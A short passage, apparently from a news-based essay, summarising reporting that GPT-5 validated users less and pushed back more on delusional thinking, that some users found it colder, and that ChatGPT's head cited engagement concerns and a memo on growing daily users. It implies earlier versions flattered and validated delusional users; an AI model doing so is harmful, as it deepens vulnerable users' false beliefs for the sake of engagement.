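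Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was colder. That October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users 5 percent by the end of the year.
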